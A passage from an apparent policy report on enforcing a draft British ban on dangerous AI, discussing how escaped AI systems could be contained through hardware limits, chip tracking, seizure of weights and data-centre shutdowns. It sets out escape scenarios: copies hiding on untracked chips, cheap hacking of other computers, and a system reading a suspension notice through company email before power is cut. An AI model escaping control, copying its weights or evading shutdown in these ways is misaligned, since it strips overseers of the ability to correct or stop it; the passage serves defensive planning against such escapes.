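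Hardware may be the most reliable limit on an escaped system. Each copy of a system as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 18 H100s, and most such chips are in large data centres whose owners can turn them off. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. The two governments could therefore switch off most of it if they agreed to.

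This limit is getting looser. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. They also describe a test in which GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, so an escaped system could break into other people's computers cheaply. If about a million AI chips have no known owner, as the figures on chip tracking suggest, they could hold more than 50,000 copies of a system the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most of those chips are busy with somebody else's work, but an escaped system would need only a few of them to keep running.

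Violations by systems like those of late 2026 therefore look reversible, and people have already stopped a few systems that escaped. The argument that a violation can't be undone is much stronger for a system far better than anything the defenders have, because its first serious escape attempt could succeed. If the authorities could undo half of all completed violations, the earlier illustrative risk of 2 percent a year would fall to 1 percent, which is still about 39 percent over 50 years.

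### What seizure can do at each stage

| Stage | What seizure can achieve | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibited project that hasn't finished | Stops the training and costs the violator its chips | Staff who know the method |
| A finished system that is still contained | Destroys the system, if the authorities find every copy | Doubt about hidden copies, and rivals who know it is possible |
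| A system beyond anyone's control | Removes one copy and some hardware | The other copies |

Seizure works best on an unfinished project. If the police take Larkfield's ten thousand chips two months into a four-month run, the company loses about $310 million in equipment and has to start again with every supplier on alert. Its engineers could try again in a few years with fewer chips, since the number needed for training keeps falling. But there would be no dangerous system to track down yet, and a backup of the half-trained model would be useless to most people.

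Once the system is finished, investigators have to find every copy. If 50 people had access to the weights and each had a 1 percent chance of keeping a copy, the chance that at least one did would be about 39 percent. Access logs and interviews would reduce the uncertainty, and the search would be much easier if the laboratory had kept its weights on a few machines with no internet connection. The law could require such storage for any system with a precursor ability, so that a later seizure would have a reasonable chance of recovering every copy.

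A suspension notice under the British draft goes to the company and must state its grounds, so Larkfield's staff would read it before anyone cut the power. If the company's AI agents handled its email, the system might read it first. Inspectors should therefore disconnect the building from the internet before they serve the notice, but the draft doesn't clearly let them do this.

Under the draft, seized weights become government property until they are destroyed, and an intelligence service might find reasons to delay destroying them. The draft's ban on operating superintelligence binds the Crown, but a seized model that was superb only at hacking wouldn't count as superintelligence, and ministers could be tempted to use it.

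Investigators may not be able to tell whether a system is still contained, because a model that had already sent a copy of itself abroad would look the same in Larkfield's data centre as one that had not. Even after a successful raid, they would have to search elsewhere for signs of an escape.

If copies were running on unknown computers, arresting Larkfield's managers would not stop the copies. Governments could try to deprive the system of computing power by shutting down data centres, which would seriously disrupt the hospitals and banks that depend on them, and could use other AI systems to search for the copies. Both methods would work better against a system that needed thousands of chips than against one that needed 18. Defenders could study the copy in Larkfield's data centre to predict what the others would do, so it would be worth keeping for a while. The British draft's exception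 for investigations would allow that, although a copy in a government laboratory could escape too.
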